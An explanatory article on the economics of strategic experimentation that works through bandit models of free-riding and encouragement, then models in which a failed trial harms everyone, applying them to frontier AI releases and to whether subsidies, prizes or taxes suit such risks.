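# When encouraging more experimentation backfires because a trial could harm everyone

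## What does it mean to experiment too little?

Underexperimentation, in economics, means that people or firms try out an uncertain technology less than would be best for all affected parties together. It arises when others can benefit from the result of one party's attempt without contributing to it. Economists call the study of such situations strategic experimentation, and they have applied it to drug trials, oil exploration and industrial research, where a failure mostly harms the party that made the attempt. Frontier AI systems, the most capable at a given time, are a harder case because a bad outcome might harm everyone. This section explains the ordinary theory first because the harder case departs from it at one point.

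Suppose four manufacturers all use the same old process, and an engineer publishes a new one. Nobody knows whether it works. If it does, it will earn about twice what the old process earns, and if it doesn't, it will earn nothing. The answer is the same for all four firms, and each can see what happens in the others' plants. A firm that switches to the new process gives up its ordinary income for as long as the trial lasts, while a firm that waits keeps its income and learns the answer just as soon. So each firm has a reason to let the others go first. All four can reason this way, and then nobody tries the new process, even though a single owner of all four plants would have tried it at length.

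A trial is any use of an uncertain technology that yields both a payoff and information about the technology. A company that sells an unproven product to the public is running a trial, as is a laboratory that tests one. The benefit that the other three manufacturers get from seeing the result is an information spillover, and holding back from a trial to learn from someone else's is free-riding. Economists say that firms experiment too little when they run fewer trials than an imagined planner, who counts the costs and benefits to everyone, would have them run. Firms fall short because even a firm that weighs its own costs and gains perfectly leaves out what its result is worth to the other three.

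### A model of waiting

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) models this story mathematically, and much of the later literature builds on its model. A "bandit" is a slot machine, and the name comes from an old problem in which a gambler must choose between machines without knowing their odds.

At every moment, each of N players divides one unit of a resource, such as a production line or a research budget, between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option yields s per unit of time. The risky option is either good for all players or bad for all players. If it is bad, it never yields anything. If it is good, successes arrive at random at a rate λ and yield g per unit of time on average, which is more than s. Players discount future income at a rate r and see one another's choices and results.

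The players assign probability p to the technology being good. A bad technology never produces a success, so a single success raises p to 1 and everybody adopts the technology. Until a success comes, p falls at the rate Kλp(1−p), where K is the total resource that all players together put into the risky option. This rate follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The more the players experiment without a success, the faster p falls. Keller and colleagues give the example of health authorities in different jurisdictions that must decide what share of patients should get a new drug. One clear cure in any jurisdiction would convince all the authorities that the drug works, while a run of failures would make them all more doubtful.

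Each decision-maker then has a cut-off belief, the probability at which it switches between running a trial and abstaining. Someone who cared only about today's income would switch where gp equals s, that is, at p = s/g. Anyone who looks ahead goes on for longer, because a success would open up a better income for good. At the cut-off the cost of a little more trial exactly matches its expected gain. The cost is the income forgone, s − gp. The gain is the chance of a success, λp, multiplied by the present value of moving permanently from s to g, which is (g − s)/r. Setting the two equal, and writing μ for r/λ, gives the cut-off for a single agent:

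p* = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs)

A planner in charge of N players gives up the same payoff for each unit of trial as a single player does, but counts the gain N times, since one success lets all N players switch. The planner's cut-off is therefore the same formula with r/(Nλ) in place of μ = r/λ, which simplifies to μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs). This cut-off falls as N rises, so the planner keeps experimenting for longer when more players can use the result.

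### Four firms and two stopping points

Let s = 1 and g = 2, as in the story of the four manufacturers, and let r = λ, so that μ = 1 for a firm on its own. Set both rates at 0.1 a year, so that the firms discount the future at ten per cent a year and a good process used by one firm produces a success about once in ten years.

A lone firm stops at p = 1/3. At that belief, running a trial means forgoing 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 of a unit of income for an expected gain of 1/3. Four firms acting as one stop at p = 1/6. A trial then means forgoing 2/3 of a unit, and each firm's expected gain is only 1/6, but the four firms' gains add up to 2/3. The lost experimentation is therefore the trials that the planner would run, but a self-interested firm would not, when p is between 1/6 and 1/3.

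Keller and colleagues show that the total amount of experimentation before everyone gives up depends only on the beliefs at the start and the end. Suppose the four firms begin at even odds, p = 1/2. They accumulate about 6.9 firm-years of unsuccessful use if they stop at the selfish cut-off of 1/3, and about 16.1 if they stop at the planner's cut-off of 1/6. A good process would go that long without a success, and so be abandoned by mistake, half the time at the selfish cut-off and a fifth of the time at the planner's. The planner accepts the remaining risk because ruling it out would cost too much.

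In the equilibrium where all four firms behave alike, they experiment no more in total than one firm would alone, because all trials stop when p falls to 1/3, whatever the number of firms. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no firm can gain by changing only its own; here each firm's strategy depends only on the current value of p.) Adding firms also slows the trials down. Solving the paper's equations with the numbers above shows that the four firms begin to hold back at p ≈ 0.48, almost as soon as they start. By the time p has fallen to 0.4, each puts less than five per cent of its resource into the new process, and all four together put in less than a fifth of what a lone firm would commit at the same p. The planner would have all four commit all of their resource.

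The firms can do better by taking turns, with one running trials while the rest watch. The more evenly they share the burden, the faster they learn. But if the number of turns is finite, the last firm has no reason to continue past 1/3. The firms can get close to the planner's cut-off of 1/6 only with an endless series of ever shorter turns, and even then they approach it more slowly than the planner would.

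### Free-riding and encouragement

The theory of many players learning from one another's trials goes back to *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999), which extended the single gambler's problem to a group. The paper treats information as a public good, which everyone can use once anyone has produced it, and identifies two opposing effects. The first is the free-rider effect described above. The second, the encouragement effect, makes it worthwhile for a firm to start experimenting earlier, because a good result today may persuade others to run trials tomorrow, and the firm will learn from those too.

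Encouragement requires that a firm's trial make later trials by others more likely, and that those later trials still be worth something to the firm that went first. In the model of Keller and colleagues, the second condition fails because only a success makes others more willing to experiment, and after a success nobody has anything left to learn. The four firms therefore give up at exactly the lone firm's cut-off. In the Bolton and Harris model, payoffs fluctuate around an unknown average, so good and bad news arrives continuously in small amounts, and firms still encourage each other to experiment, although they also still free-ride.

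### How firm is the diagnosis?

In both models, a firm's strategy depends only on the current belief, so it cannot punish a rival for having shirked last month. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) lifts that restriction, letting firms threaten to stop all trials for good if anyone holds back. A firm that shirks would then lose the help of all the others, so each firm weighs a trial much as the planner would.

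Whether the threat works depends on how news arrives. In the Bolton and Harris model, news arrives continuously and in small amounts, so a bit of good news barely changes the players' belief. Near the planner's cut-off, each player would therefore still rather stop if the others stopped, so the threat stays credible and fully efficient equilibria exist. After a conclusive success, everyone wants the technology, so no one would carry out the punishment. Free-riding is therefore harder to prevent when a single result settles the question. Hörner and colleagues also regard the endless series of ever shorter turns as a quirk of continuous time that has no counterpart when players act at intervals.

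Players could sustain the efficient equilibria that Hörner and colleagues describe, but real players may settle for less. Hörner and colleagues report a laboratory experiment in which Hoelzemann and Klein used the setting with conclusive successes. The subjects took turns, much as in the simpler equilibria of Keller and colleagues, instead of playing the best available equilibrium.

Hodgson (2024), in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, studied British drilling in the North Sea from 1964 to 1990. Oil deposits cluster, so an exploration well on one block also provides information about nearby blocks. Hodgson estimated that firms learned the results of a rival's well with a probability of 64 per cent. In a simulation that removed the incentive to wait for those results, exploration happened about a year and a half earlier and the industry's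 surplus rose by 52 per cent. The exact size of that gain is uncertain, because it comes from a model fitted to drilling records and no government has tried the policy. The result still suggests that waiting for others to experiment can be costly in a real industry.

The same study also measured the loss when firms cannot see one another's results and so drill in places that a rival already knows to be barren. When Hodgson let all results flow freely in the simulation and held the incentive to wait fixed, surplus rose by 24 per cent. In an earlier theoretical paper on the same industry, *Asymmetric Information, Information Externalities, and Efficiency*, Hendricks and Kovenock (1989) found that private information can lead firms to drill too much where they think a large pool of oil is likely and too little where they think it unlikely.

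How much players experiment depends heavily on whether they can see each other's results. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Heidhues, Rady and Strack, 2015) compares the two cases. When payoffs are public, players stop experimenting where a lone agent would, even if a mediator helps them coordinate. When payoffs are private and the players can talk, they can sometimes reach the outcome a social planner would choose, provided that a good technology does not succeed too often.

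*Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026) studies two players who take turns and cannot talk. Each sees whether the other ran a trial but not how it went. A player who has had a success keeps using the technology, so persistence suggests success, but it might also be a bluff. An unsuccessful player who is about to give up can run one more trial to convince the other that something has worked, which leads the other to run a further trial. The bluffer eventually learns from two trials after running only one of them. This new form of encouragement keeps both players experimenting at levels of pessimism where they would have stopped if they could see each other's failures.

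Renault and colleagues prove that hidden results never lead to fewer trials than public ones, which is close to the reverse of the usual diagnosis. They also prove tighter bounds for equilibria in which players do not randomise. If the technology is bad, two players together run at least the planner's number of trials minus two, and at most twice the planner's number. For example, if the planner would give up after ten failures, the players give up after a total of between eight and twenty. The upper bound is double because neither player can see the other's failures, so each may have to go through roughly as many as the planner would have needed in total. For some parameter values the total gets arbitrarily close to double, and with more players the upper bound grows in proportion to their number.

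These bounds hold only if the players start out optimistic enough for a lone player to run a trial, and if each takes the other's return to the safe option as a sign that earlier trials failed. Equilibria without randomisation also do not always exist, and they tend to disappear when players are very patient. Even so, the result shows that competition does not always lead to too little experimentation. The classic shortfall arises when rivals see each other's results. When companies keep their failures to themselves, wasteful repetition is at least as plausible, so anyone who claims that an industry runs too few trials needs to explain who can see whose results.

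### What the usual remedies take for granted

For industries that run too few trials, economists have proposed research subsidies, prizes, joint research among rivals, exclusive rights over results, and rules on how soon results must become public.

The basic models, and most of the case for these remedies, rest on the assumption that whoever runs a trial bears the whole cost of its failure. In Keller and colleagues' model, other players' actions affect a player's payoff only by changing what everyone believes. If a rival's trial fails, the other firms become less hopeful but lose no income. The planner therefore counts only one cost, the income forgone by whoever runs the trial, and counts every effect on bystanders as a benefit. When results are public, this comparison can show that there are too few trials but never that there are too many. The assumption is reasonable for a dry oil well,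 but less so for an oil spill, because the damage spreads beyond the area the driller is licensed to drill.

Releasing a frontier AI system may break the assumption altogether. The release is a trial in which the company earns revenue and everyone learns how the system behaves in use. But if the system proves dangerous, it can harm people who never used it and had no say in the decision. If that harm were severe and irreversible, a rival that had prudently waited would suffer it too.

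## What changes when a failed trial harms everyone?

In the models described so far, players wait for a success that may never come, and they lose hope as they wait. With a technology that may be dangerous, they wait for an accident instead, and each year without one makes them less afraid. This affects how people experiment even when an accident hurts only the person who caused it, but the effect is far larger when an accident hurts everyone. From here on, d is the probability that the technology is dangerous, so a high d is a reason to abstain, unlike a high p in the earlier model.

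### When silence is reassuring

*Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies machines whose failure rate nobody knows in advance. In its example, aircraft manufacturers wanted to replace nickel-cadmium batteries with lighter lithium-ion ones. After investigators suspected lithium-ion batteries of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus learned from this without having a fire of its own and went back to nickel-cadmium in its A350.

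The setup is the same as in the good-news model, except that the N players now choose between an old machine, which costs c per unit of time, and a new one. If the new machine is harmless, it costs nothing to run. If it is dangerous, it breaks down at random at a rate λ, and each breakdown costs its user h on average, so it is more expensive to run than the old machine. Each player pays only for its own breakdowns.

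In the simplest version, a harmless machine never breaks down, so one breakdown anywhere raises d to 1 and all players switch back for good. Until then, d falls at the rate Kλd(1−d), where K is again the total resource in the risky option. This is the same formula that governed p, but now the longer the players go without a breakdown, the further they are from the point where they would give up. A group that starts using the new machine therefore continues until the first breakdown, while a group that is too worried to start never learns anything about it.

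The cut-off belief follows from comparing those two courses. Suppose all players use the new machine until the first breakdown. If the machine is harmless, they pay nothing. If it is dangerous, then at some random date one of them pays h and all of them go back to paying c for ever. Averaged over time and discounted at the rate r, this costs each player d × Nλ/(r + Nλ) × (rh/N + c). Starting is worthwhile for the group if that is less than c, so the planner's cut-off is

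d*(N) = (r + Nλ)c / ((rh + Nc)λ)

Keller and Rady illustrate their results with r = 1, c = 2, h = 8 and λ = 1. A player who cared only about today's costs would use the new machine if d were below 0.25. A lone player who looks ahead accepts a d of up to 0.4, because trying the machine might lead to permanently lower costs. Two players acting as one accept a d of up to 0.5.

Two self-interested players end up in between. Solving for the equilibrium in which both behave alike gives a cut-off of about 0.46, so a second player extends experimentation beyond what a lone player would do. This is the encouragement effect, which was missing from the good-news model of Keller and colleagues. A quiet trial is only weak good news, so it makes the other player more willing to run trials and still leaves both with something to learn.

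The two players still free-ride. They put everything into the new machine only when d is below 1/3. At d = 0.4 each commits less than 30 per cent of its resource, while the planner would have both commit all of it. In the range where players hold back, they would also turn down free but weak evidence about the machine, because it would change how much the other player experiments, and on average that would leave both worse off.

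Keller and Rady find that a player who lets the other go first can end up worse off than the volunteer. This happens in an equilibrium where one of two players experiments while trials are most risky, and the other watches and then takes over when they look safer. The watcher gains nothing from the early trials because it has to run the later ones, and the volunteer free-rides for longer.

When a breakdown harms only the player who ran the trial, self-interested players are always at least as reluctant to experiment as the planner would be. The usual conclusion that players experiment too little therefore still holds when trials can bring bad news, but it can fail when a breakdown harms everyone.

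### Making everyone pay for the accident

A damage spillover is the harm that a failed trial does to people who did not run it. Pitsuwan (2022), in *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk*, adds one to a version of Keller and Rady's model in which time passes in steps. The players are now generations that each live for two periods, young and then old, and only the young decide whether to run a trial.

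A trial gives the young a private benefit b, between 0 and 1, and abstaining gives them nothing. For artificial intelligence, Pitsuwan suggests interpreting abstention as waiting to advance the technology until society knows more about its dangers. If the technology is harmless, trials never cause a catastrophe. If it is dangerous, each trial causes one with probability λ, which lowers the payoffs of the young and the old by 1 each. Because λ is greater than b, nobody would use a technology they knew was dangerous.

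After a catastrophe everyone knows the truth and trials end. After a quiet trial, Bayes' rule gives the next generation a lower belief:

d′ = d(1 − λ) / (1 − dλ)

If λ = 0.5, each quiet trial halves the odds that the technology is dangerous. If d starts at 1/2, it falls to 1/3 after one quiet trial, 1/5 after two and 1/9 after three.

The old get no benefit from a trial but can still suffer from one. Each generation therefore has to think about what its successors will do. Let a equal 1 if this generation runs a trial and 0 if it does not, and let a′ be the same for the next generation. With a discount factor δ, which says how much a loss in the next period counts today, a generation's payoff is

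(b − dλ)a − δ(1 − dλa)d′λa′

A generation's payoff has two parts. The first is the benefit of its own trial minus the expected damage to itself in youth. The second is the damage it can expect in old age if the next generation runs a trial. The payoff leaves out the damage that its trial does to those who are already old, and what later generations learn.

### Caution and preemption

How much a young generation will risk depends on what it expects from the next one. The figures below are calculated from Pitsuwan's formulas with b = 0.2, λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. They don't describe any real technology, and he warns that the model cannot produce numbers for policy.

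If the next generation will abstain in any case, the young compare b with dλ and run a trial if d is below b/λ = 0.4. If the next generation will run a trial only after this one does so safely, a trial now also exposes the young to a second danger in old age, and they accept a d of only up to b/(λ(1 + δ(1 − λ))) = 0.276. If the next generation will run a trial whether or not this one does, unless a catastrophe happens first, the young face danger in old age even if they abstain. Their own trial then adds less danger overall, because a catastrophe now would deter the next generation and spare the young the risk of another one later, so they accept a d of up to b/(λ(1 − δλ)) = 0.727.

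Such expectations can be self-fulfilling. With these numbers, any cut-off between 0.276 and 0.727 is an equilibrium if each generation expects the next to use it. Pitsuwan calls equilibria with cut-offs up to 0.4 cautious and those with higher cut-offs preemptive.

Suppose d = 0.35 and every generation uses a cut-off of 0.3. On its own, a trial would be worth 0.2 − 0.175 = 0.025 to the young. But a quiet trial would lower d to 0.21, and the next generation would then go ahead, at an expected loss to today's young of about 0.079. This loss is larger than the gain, so the young abstain. Since nobody learns anything, d stays at 0.35 and every later generation abstains too.

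Now suppose d = 0.65 and the cut-off is 0.7. If the young abstain, their successors run a trial anyway, and the young have an expected loss of 0.293. If the young run a trial themselves, their expected loss over both periods is 0.271. They would prefer that nobody tried the technology, but each generation runs a trial because it expects the next one to.

The planner's choice depends on two totals. If the technology is harmless, letting trials continue yields 0.2 in every period, which is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 today. If it is dangerous, each trial yields 0.2 but carries a 0.5 chance of a loss of 2 (1 for the young and 1 for the old). Trials stop once harm occurs, so the total is (0.2 − 1)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = −1.45. The planner lets trials begin if the gain, weighted by 1 − d, exceeds the loss, weighted by d, which is true when d is below 0.579.

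So, in the same model with the same numbers, the planner would run the trial that the cautious generations refuse at 0.35 and forbid the one that the preemptive generations run at 0.65. The young ignore what later generations could learn (the information spillover), which pushes them towards too few trials, but they also ignore the harm to the old (the damage spillover), which pushes them towards too many.

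Pitsuwan shows that the two can cancel out. With b and λ as above, some equilibrium matches the planner exactly if δ is between about 0.61 and 0.96. Every equilibrium has too many trials below that range and too few above it. He calls the match surprising but sensitive, and it disappears in several variants of the model. For example, if the game has a fixed end date, the only remaining equilibrium is the one with a cut-off of 0.4, because the last generation has no successors and each earlier one can reason backwards from there.

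### When the damage never ends

The analysis so far assumed that the catastrophe does harm for only one period. Pitsuwan also solves the case of a shared catastrophe, in which one trial permanently harms everyone. Everyone alive then loses 1 in every period after the catastrophe, including people not yet born when it happened.

At δ = 0.9, the present value of the damage rises from 2 to 20. The generation that ran the trial bears 1 in youth and 0.9 in old age, or 1.9 of the 20. Its share of the damage falls from half, when the damage lasted one period, to less than a tenth.

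The planner's calculation has the same form as before. A harmless technology is still worth 2, but letting trials run with a dangerous one is now worth (0.2 − 0.5 × 20)/0.55 = −17.8. The planner's cut-off therefore drops from 0.579 to 0.101.

The generations become more careful too, since a catastrophe in their youth would still harm them in old age. This also removes the reason for preemption, because a generation can no longer spare itself a later disaster by causing one first. Their cut-offs now range from 0.170 to 0.276, but even in the most cautious equilibrium they accept a higher risk than the planner would.

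| Who bears the damage, and for how long | Planner's cut-off | Equilibrium cut-offs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the generation that runs the trial, one period | 0.786 | 0.400 | Too few trials |
| Everyone alive, one period | 0.579 | 0.276 to 0.727 | Too few or too many |
| Everyone alive, four periods | 0.254 | 0.170 to 0.276 | Too few or too many |
| Everyone alive, for ever | 0.101 | 0.170 to 0.276 | Too many trials |

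Suppose a technology has a 15 per cent chance of being dangerous (d = 0.15). When damage is permanent, the first generation runs a trial in every equilibrium. Each later generation does the same, with more confidence that the technology is safe, as long as no catastrophe has occurred. If the technology is dangerous, the trials will almost certainly continue until one causes the catastrophe. The generations therefore accept close to a 15 per cent chance of permanent harm to everyone after them, which the planner would refuse.

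In this model, permanent damage leads to too many trials for every permitted value of b, λ and δ. The planner's cut-off is below the lowest equilibrium cut-off whenever (1 − δ(1 − λ))(1 + δ(2 − λ)) is less than 2 + δb. Multiplying out this product shows that it is never more than 1 + δ, which is below 2.

The harm does not have to be permanent, either. With b, λ and δ as above, damage that lasts two or three periods still leaves every equilibrium with too few trials. If it lasts four to seven periods, the planner's cut-off lies within the range of the equilibria, and from eight periods on it lies below all of them. A period in the model is half a lifetime, so the change is complete once the damage lasts about four lifetimes. Someone who applies the ordinary theory to a technology is therefore judging how fast the world would recover from that technology's worst failure.

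Patience also has opposite effects in the two cases. When damage lasts one period, a more patient planner wants more trials, because the harm soon passes but the knowledge is useful forever. As δ approaches 1, this planner would try a technology that was almost certain to be dangerous. When damage is permanent, the planner's cut-off falls as δ rises, approaching b/(b + 2), or about 0.09 here. Concern for future generations is therefore a reason to run more trials when the damage is temporary and fewer when it is permanent.

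### From a subsidy to a tax

Whether a government should encourage or discourage trials also depends on how long the damage lasts. Suppose each generation weighs only the direct effects of its own trial on itself and does not try to influence its successors. If the damage lasts one period, each generation stops at d = 0.4, while the planner would continue to 0.579. To close the gap, a government would have to subsidize the young by 0.579 × 0.5 − 0.2, or about 0.089, per trial.

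With permanent damage, the same generation counts a loss of 1.9 instead of 1 and stops at d = 0.211, while the planner would stop at 0.101. A government now has to take away 0.2 − 0.101 × 0.5 × 1.9, or about 0.104 per trial, which is just over half the private benefit.

The private benefit of a trial, its chance of causing a catastrophe and what people learn when it doesn't cause one are the same in both cases. The information spillover that justified the subsidy remains, but the damage spillover now outweighs it. A government that mistook permanent damage for temporary damage and paid the subsidy of 0.089 would raise the generation's cut-off from 0.211 to 0.305, which is three times the planner's cut-off.

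A tax is right for permanent damage at any value of δ, but the answer for temporary damage depends on δ. A subsidy is right in that case only if δ is above 1/(1 + λ − b), which is about 0.77 here. If people discount the future more heavily than that, the knowledge is worth less to the planner and a tax is right even for temporary damage.

### Giving a say to those at risk

Pitsuwan finds that, for one-period damage, giving a vote to people who are harmed by trials but have no part in the decision can make things worse. When the young and the old choose together with equal weight, the decision reflects the harm to both generations, which removes the damage spillover. But the only equilibria that remain have too few trials, whatever the discount factor.

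With the numbers used above, the cut-offs under equal say run from 0.163 to 0.258, compared with 0.579 for the planner. The old have nothing to gain from a trial, so their vote counts against it. The people who would gain most from the knowledge are not yet born, so they have no vote. The young are still indifferent to later generations, but equal say removes the recklessness that partly made up for this before the reform.

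Pitsuwan finds that giving the old a minority share of power can help, but only where the young would run too many trials on their own. At δ = 0.5, for instance, every equilibrium has too many trials when the young decide alone. If the young hold about 68 per cent of the power, one equilibrium matches the planner's choice. Where the young alone would run too few trials, giving the old any power makes the shortfall worse.

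The warning is weaker when the damage is permanent. The young and old of one period would then together bear 1.9 + 1 = 2.9 of the total loss of 20. If they gave equal weight to a trial's direct effects on each group, they would stop at d = 0.138. That is closer to the planner's 0.101 than the 0.211 at which the young alone would stop, but it is still too high, because even a fair vote among the living excludes the later generations who would bear most of the loss.

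### When the disaster would hit the users themselves

Fear of a shared catastrophe can keep people from acting recklessly, even without a regulator, if those who might cause it would also suffer its full effects. *Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert, 2017) shows this for natural resources that collapse if people overuse them.

One of his examples is a freshwater reservoir near the sea. Several users draw from it, and rain refills it every year. If they ever draw too much, salt water flows in and ruins it for good. They know the amount they use now is safe, because nothing has happened so far, but they don't know how much more they could take.

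Suppose first that the users know the limit. If all the others stay within it, a user can either take a large amount once and lose the water forever, or take an equal share of the safe amount every year. If the safe amount is large enough, each user prefers the yearly share, so caution is an equilibrium. Emptying the reservoir is always an equilibrium too, because a user who expects the others to empty it has nothing left to protect and does best by taking as much as possible.

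In Diekert's worked example, a user's benefit is the square root of the amount they consume, and the discount factor is 0.8. Five users can remain cautious if the safe amount is at least about 17 per cent of the reservoir. Ten users need at least about 29 per cent, because each has a smaller share of the safe amount and is more tempted to grab.

If the users don't know the limit, they can learn about it only by taking more water. When nothing happens, they learn that the new amount is safe, but not how close they are to the limit. Diekert shows that they should experiment at most once. Raising use from one level to another carries the same chance of disaster whether they do it in one step or ten, and one step gets them the extra water sooner. If the reservoir survives that step, they should keep their use at the new level permanently. The more water they already know is safe, the smaller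 the step should be, because they have more to lose.

The same holds when several users act in their own interest, except that the step is usually too large, because each user keeps the extra water it takes but shares the risk with the others. The information spillover encourages steps that are too small, since everyone benefits when one user learns that a higher level is safe, but in most cases this effect is too weak to offset the first.

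In the worked example, the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the whole reservoir. A planner would stop experimenting once about 38 per cent of the reservoir was known to be safe. Five users in the cautious equilibrium would stop at about 53 per cent, and ten users at about 64 per cent. If 60 per cent is already known to be safe, five self-interested users will take no further risk, just as the planner would.

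If only 30 per cent of the reservoir is known to be safe to use, the planner would go up to 39 per cent and accept a 13 per cent chance of disaster. Five users would go to 62.5 per cent, with a 46 per cent chance of disaster, and ten would go to about 92 per cent, with an 88 per cent chance. This is still the more cautious of the two equilibria, because in the other the users empty the reservoir at once.

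It is uncertain how likely people are to settle on caution. In the example with ten users, Diekert finds that caution is still the better choice over a wide range of starting points, even for a user who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that all the others will grab. He also cites a laboratory experiment by Bochet and colleagues in which participants failed to coordinate on the cautious equilibrium. He notes that it is unclear whether they could talk to one another, which has proved crucial in other experiments.

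*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has the same logic in a model of two AI firms, where a common disaster would end both firms' profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low, holding back is the only one when it is high, and both are equilibria in between.

Decision-makers are this cautious only if a disaster would take away nearly everything they stand to gain. In Diekert's model, the disaster affects only the users themselves, so the planner counts nobody else. The generations in Pitsuwan's model would each bear only a small part of a permanent loss, so they take the risk. An AI developer has some reason for restraint, as in Diekert's model, because a large enough disaster would ruin the company. But as in Pitsuwan's, most of the harm would fall on others. Concern for its own survival could therefore make the developer hold back, but not as much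 as it should.

A shared threshold does not by itself produce this restraint. Chen (2020), in *A revision game of experimentation on a common threshold*, studies players who save money by lowering some costly action, such as a margin of safety. The lowest safe level is the same for all of them, but none of them knows what it is. A player who goes below it suffers a costly breakdown and leaves the game, but in the basic version the others are unharmed. The players lower their actions gradually, and they move more slowly when there are more of them, because each can learn from someone else's breakdown. Diekert's users would all be harmed at once, so they can't learn this way, and they take their risk in one step. Chen also extends the model to breakdowns that harm other players, where the information spillover and the damage spillover compete as they do in Pitsuwan's model.

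### What the models leave out

The technology in these models is usually either harmless or dangerous, and one accident proves that it is dangerous. Real accidents are often harder to interpret. Keller and Rady also solve a version in which even a good machine breaks down occasionally, so a single breakdown need not end the trials. In that version, players still encourage one another to experiment, and free-riding still limits how much they do. It matters less whether a shared catastrophe is conclusive evidence, because it harms everyone however they interpret it.

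The assumption of a constant hazard matters more. A run of trials without a catastrophe is reassuring only because each trial repeats the last one, with the same chance λ of a catastrophe if the technology is dangerous. Pitsuwan makes this assumption to keep the model solvable and says that future work should relax it. The hazard might fall as society learns to handle the technology, or rise as errors accumulate and hostile uses spread. With AI, releasing a more capable system does not repeat the earlier trial, and if the hazard rises with capability, people who apply Bayes' rule with a fixed λ after ten releases without a catastrophe will be too confident that the eleventh is safe.

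These models also offer no contained test, meaning a trial whose failure would do little or no harm outside the test. A generation in Pitsuwan's model can learn about the technology only by exposing everyone to it. When damage is permanent and d = 0.3, nobody runs a trial, and the planner agrees, even though there is a 70 per cent chance that the technology is harmless and would be worth 2. If a harmless test could settle the question, it would be worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 to all generations together, or seven times the benefit of a single trial. Because such a test would not harm other generations, the ordinary problem of too little experimentation would return. The young would gain only 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 from the test during their own lives, so they would give up no more than a tenth of its total value to run it.

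## Which remedies would make matters worse?

Some remedies for underexperimentation lead people to run more trials, and others let more people learn from each trial. The difference matters little when a failed trial harms only the party that ran it. But if a trial might harm everyone, remedies that add trials also add to that risk.

Suppose each trial of a technology has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in n trials is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 4.9 per cent for five trials, 18.2 per cent for twenty and 63.4 per cent for a hundred.

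Quiet trials offer only a little reassurance when the hazard is this rare, because even a dangerous technology gets through most trials without incident. If d starts at 15 per cent, Bayes' rule lowers it to 14.4 per cent after five quiet trials and to 12.6 per cent after twenty. Going from five trials to twenty nearly quadruples the risk but should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger. People also learn other things from trials, such as whether the technology is useful, and most of the remedies aim to speed up that learning.

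### Sharing the cost of a trial

A subsidy pays part of the income that a firm gives up during a trial. In the earlier example, four manufacturers each earn 1 a year from the old process and would earn 2 from the new one if it works. If the chance that it works has fallen to one in four, a year's trial costs a firm 0.5 in lost income and brings it an expected gain of only 0.25, while the other three firms together can expect to gain 0.75 from the result. If the government pays half the cost, the firm breaks even and the trial can go ahead.

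In an analysis of such subsidies discussed by Hörner and colleagues, Besanko, Tong and Wu find that a funding agency can design its programme to overcome free-riding if raising public money causes no damage elsewhere in the economy. If it does cause damage, even the subsidy that best protects against underinvestment leaves firms investing less than they could.

The case for the subsidy assumes that the lost income is the trial's whole cost. In the example, the trial brings the four firms a combined net gain of 0.5, so it is worth subsidising only if the expected damage to others is smaller than that. A 1 per cent chance of damage worth ten years of one firm's old income is an expected harm of 0.1, and the subsidy is still worthwhile. If the damage is worth a hundred years of income, the expected harm rises to 1, and the government is paying for a net loss. If the damage would be permanent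 and affect everyone, the right policy is a tax instead of a subsidy, as in Pitsuwan's model.

Cost-sharing is worse still if the government also promises to cover part of the damage. In Pitsuwan's example with permanent damage, a generation that weighed only the direct effects of its own trial would have a cut-off of 0.211, which is already above the planner's. Covering half of that generation's loss would raise its cut-off to 0.421.

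### Prizes and exclusive rights

A prize increases the reward for success, and its organiser can also decide what the contestants learn about one another. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, study an organiser who wants one success and doesn't know whether the innovation is possible. They show that the organiser can sometimes do better by keeping all results secret until the end and splitting the prize equally among everyone who succeeded than with the obvious design of announcing each result immediately and giving the whole prize to the first contestant to succeed.

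We can see why by putting numbers into their two-round example. Two contestants compete for a prize of 120, and each attempt costs 10. There is a 50% chance that the innovation is possible, and if it is, each attempt has a 50% chance of success. If results are public and both contestants fail in the first round, the chance that the innovation is possible falls to 20%. A second attempt is then worth only 9, so both quit. If results are secret, a contestant who failed knows that the other may have succeeded, which would mean that the innovation is possible and half the prize is still available. A second attempt is then worth 12.5, so both continue.

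Secrecy raises the expected number of attempts from 2 to 3.5 and the chance of a success from 37.5 to 46.9 per cent. This is worthwhile if a failed attempt wastes only the contestant's time. If attempts are hazardous, the organiser has caused more of them by hiding the failures that would have made people stop, and some of the extra attempts happen after another contestant has already succeeded. Halac and colleagues also find that extra contestants can raise the chance of success even if they bring no special skill, which gives the organiser a reason to attract more of them.

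Whether a prize makes matters worse depends largely on what it rewards. In 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars for a 10 per cent improvement in the accuracy of its film recommendations, and a team that failed did the public no harm. An organiser could also offer a prize for performance in a contained test, where failure would be similarly harmless to the public.

Exclusive rights over trial data, like patents, discourage waiting by making a rival's success less useful to everyone else. Wu (2024), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, finds that research is efficient only if losing the race leaves a firm about as well off as it was before. Firms that gain from someone else's discovery free-ride, and firms that are left worse off by it work too hard on failing projects because they fear a rival will get there first.

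For the four manufacturers, a success raises their joint income from 4 to 8. If all of them can copy the process for free, each gains 1 from a rival's success and prefers to wait. If the three losers must pay the winner everything they earn above their old income, they gain nothing from a rival's success. The winner gains the whole 4, so each firm will keep experimenting for as long as the planner would. Wu shows that such a contract works even if the firms can't see how much effort the others put in.

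A shared hazard upsets this balance, because the winner collects everyone's gains but bears only its own share of the damage. A court could correct this only by making the winner pay for the harm to everyone else, which no firm could afford after a shared catastrophe. Exclusive rights over data can also hide a danger from rivals, who may then repeat the trial that revealed it. Any such right should at least exclude evidence of danger.

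### Deadlines

Bonatti and Hörner (2011) show in *Collaborating* that free-riding makes teams procrastinate as well as work less. Effort declines as the project continues without success, and a larger team takes longer to succeed. A deadline helps because it limits how long anyone can wait for the others.

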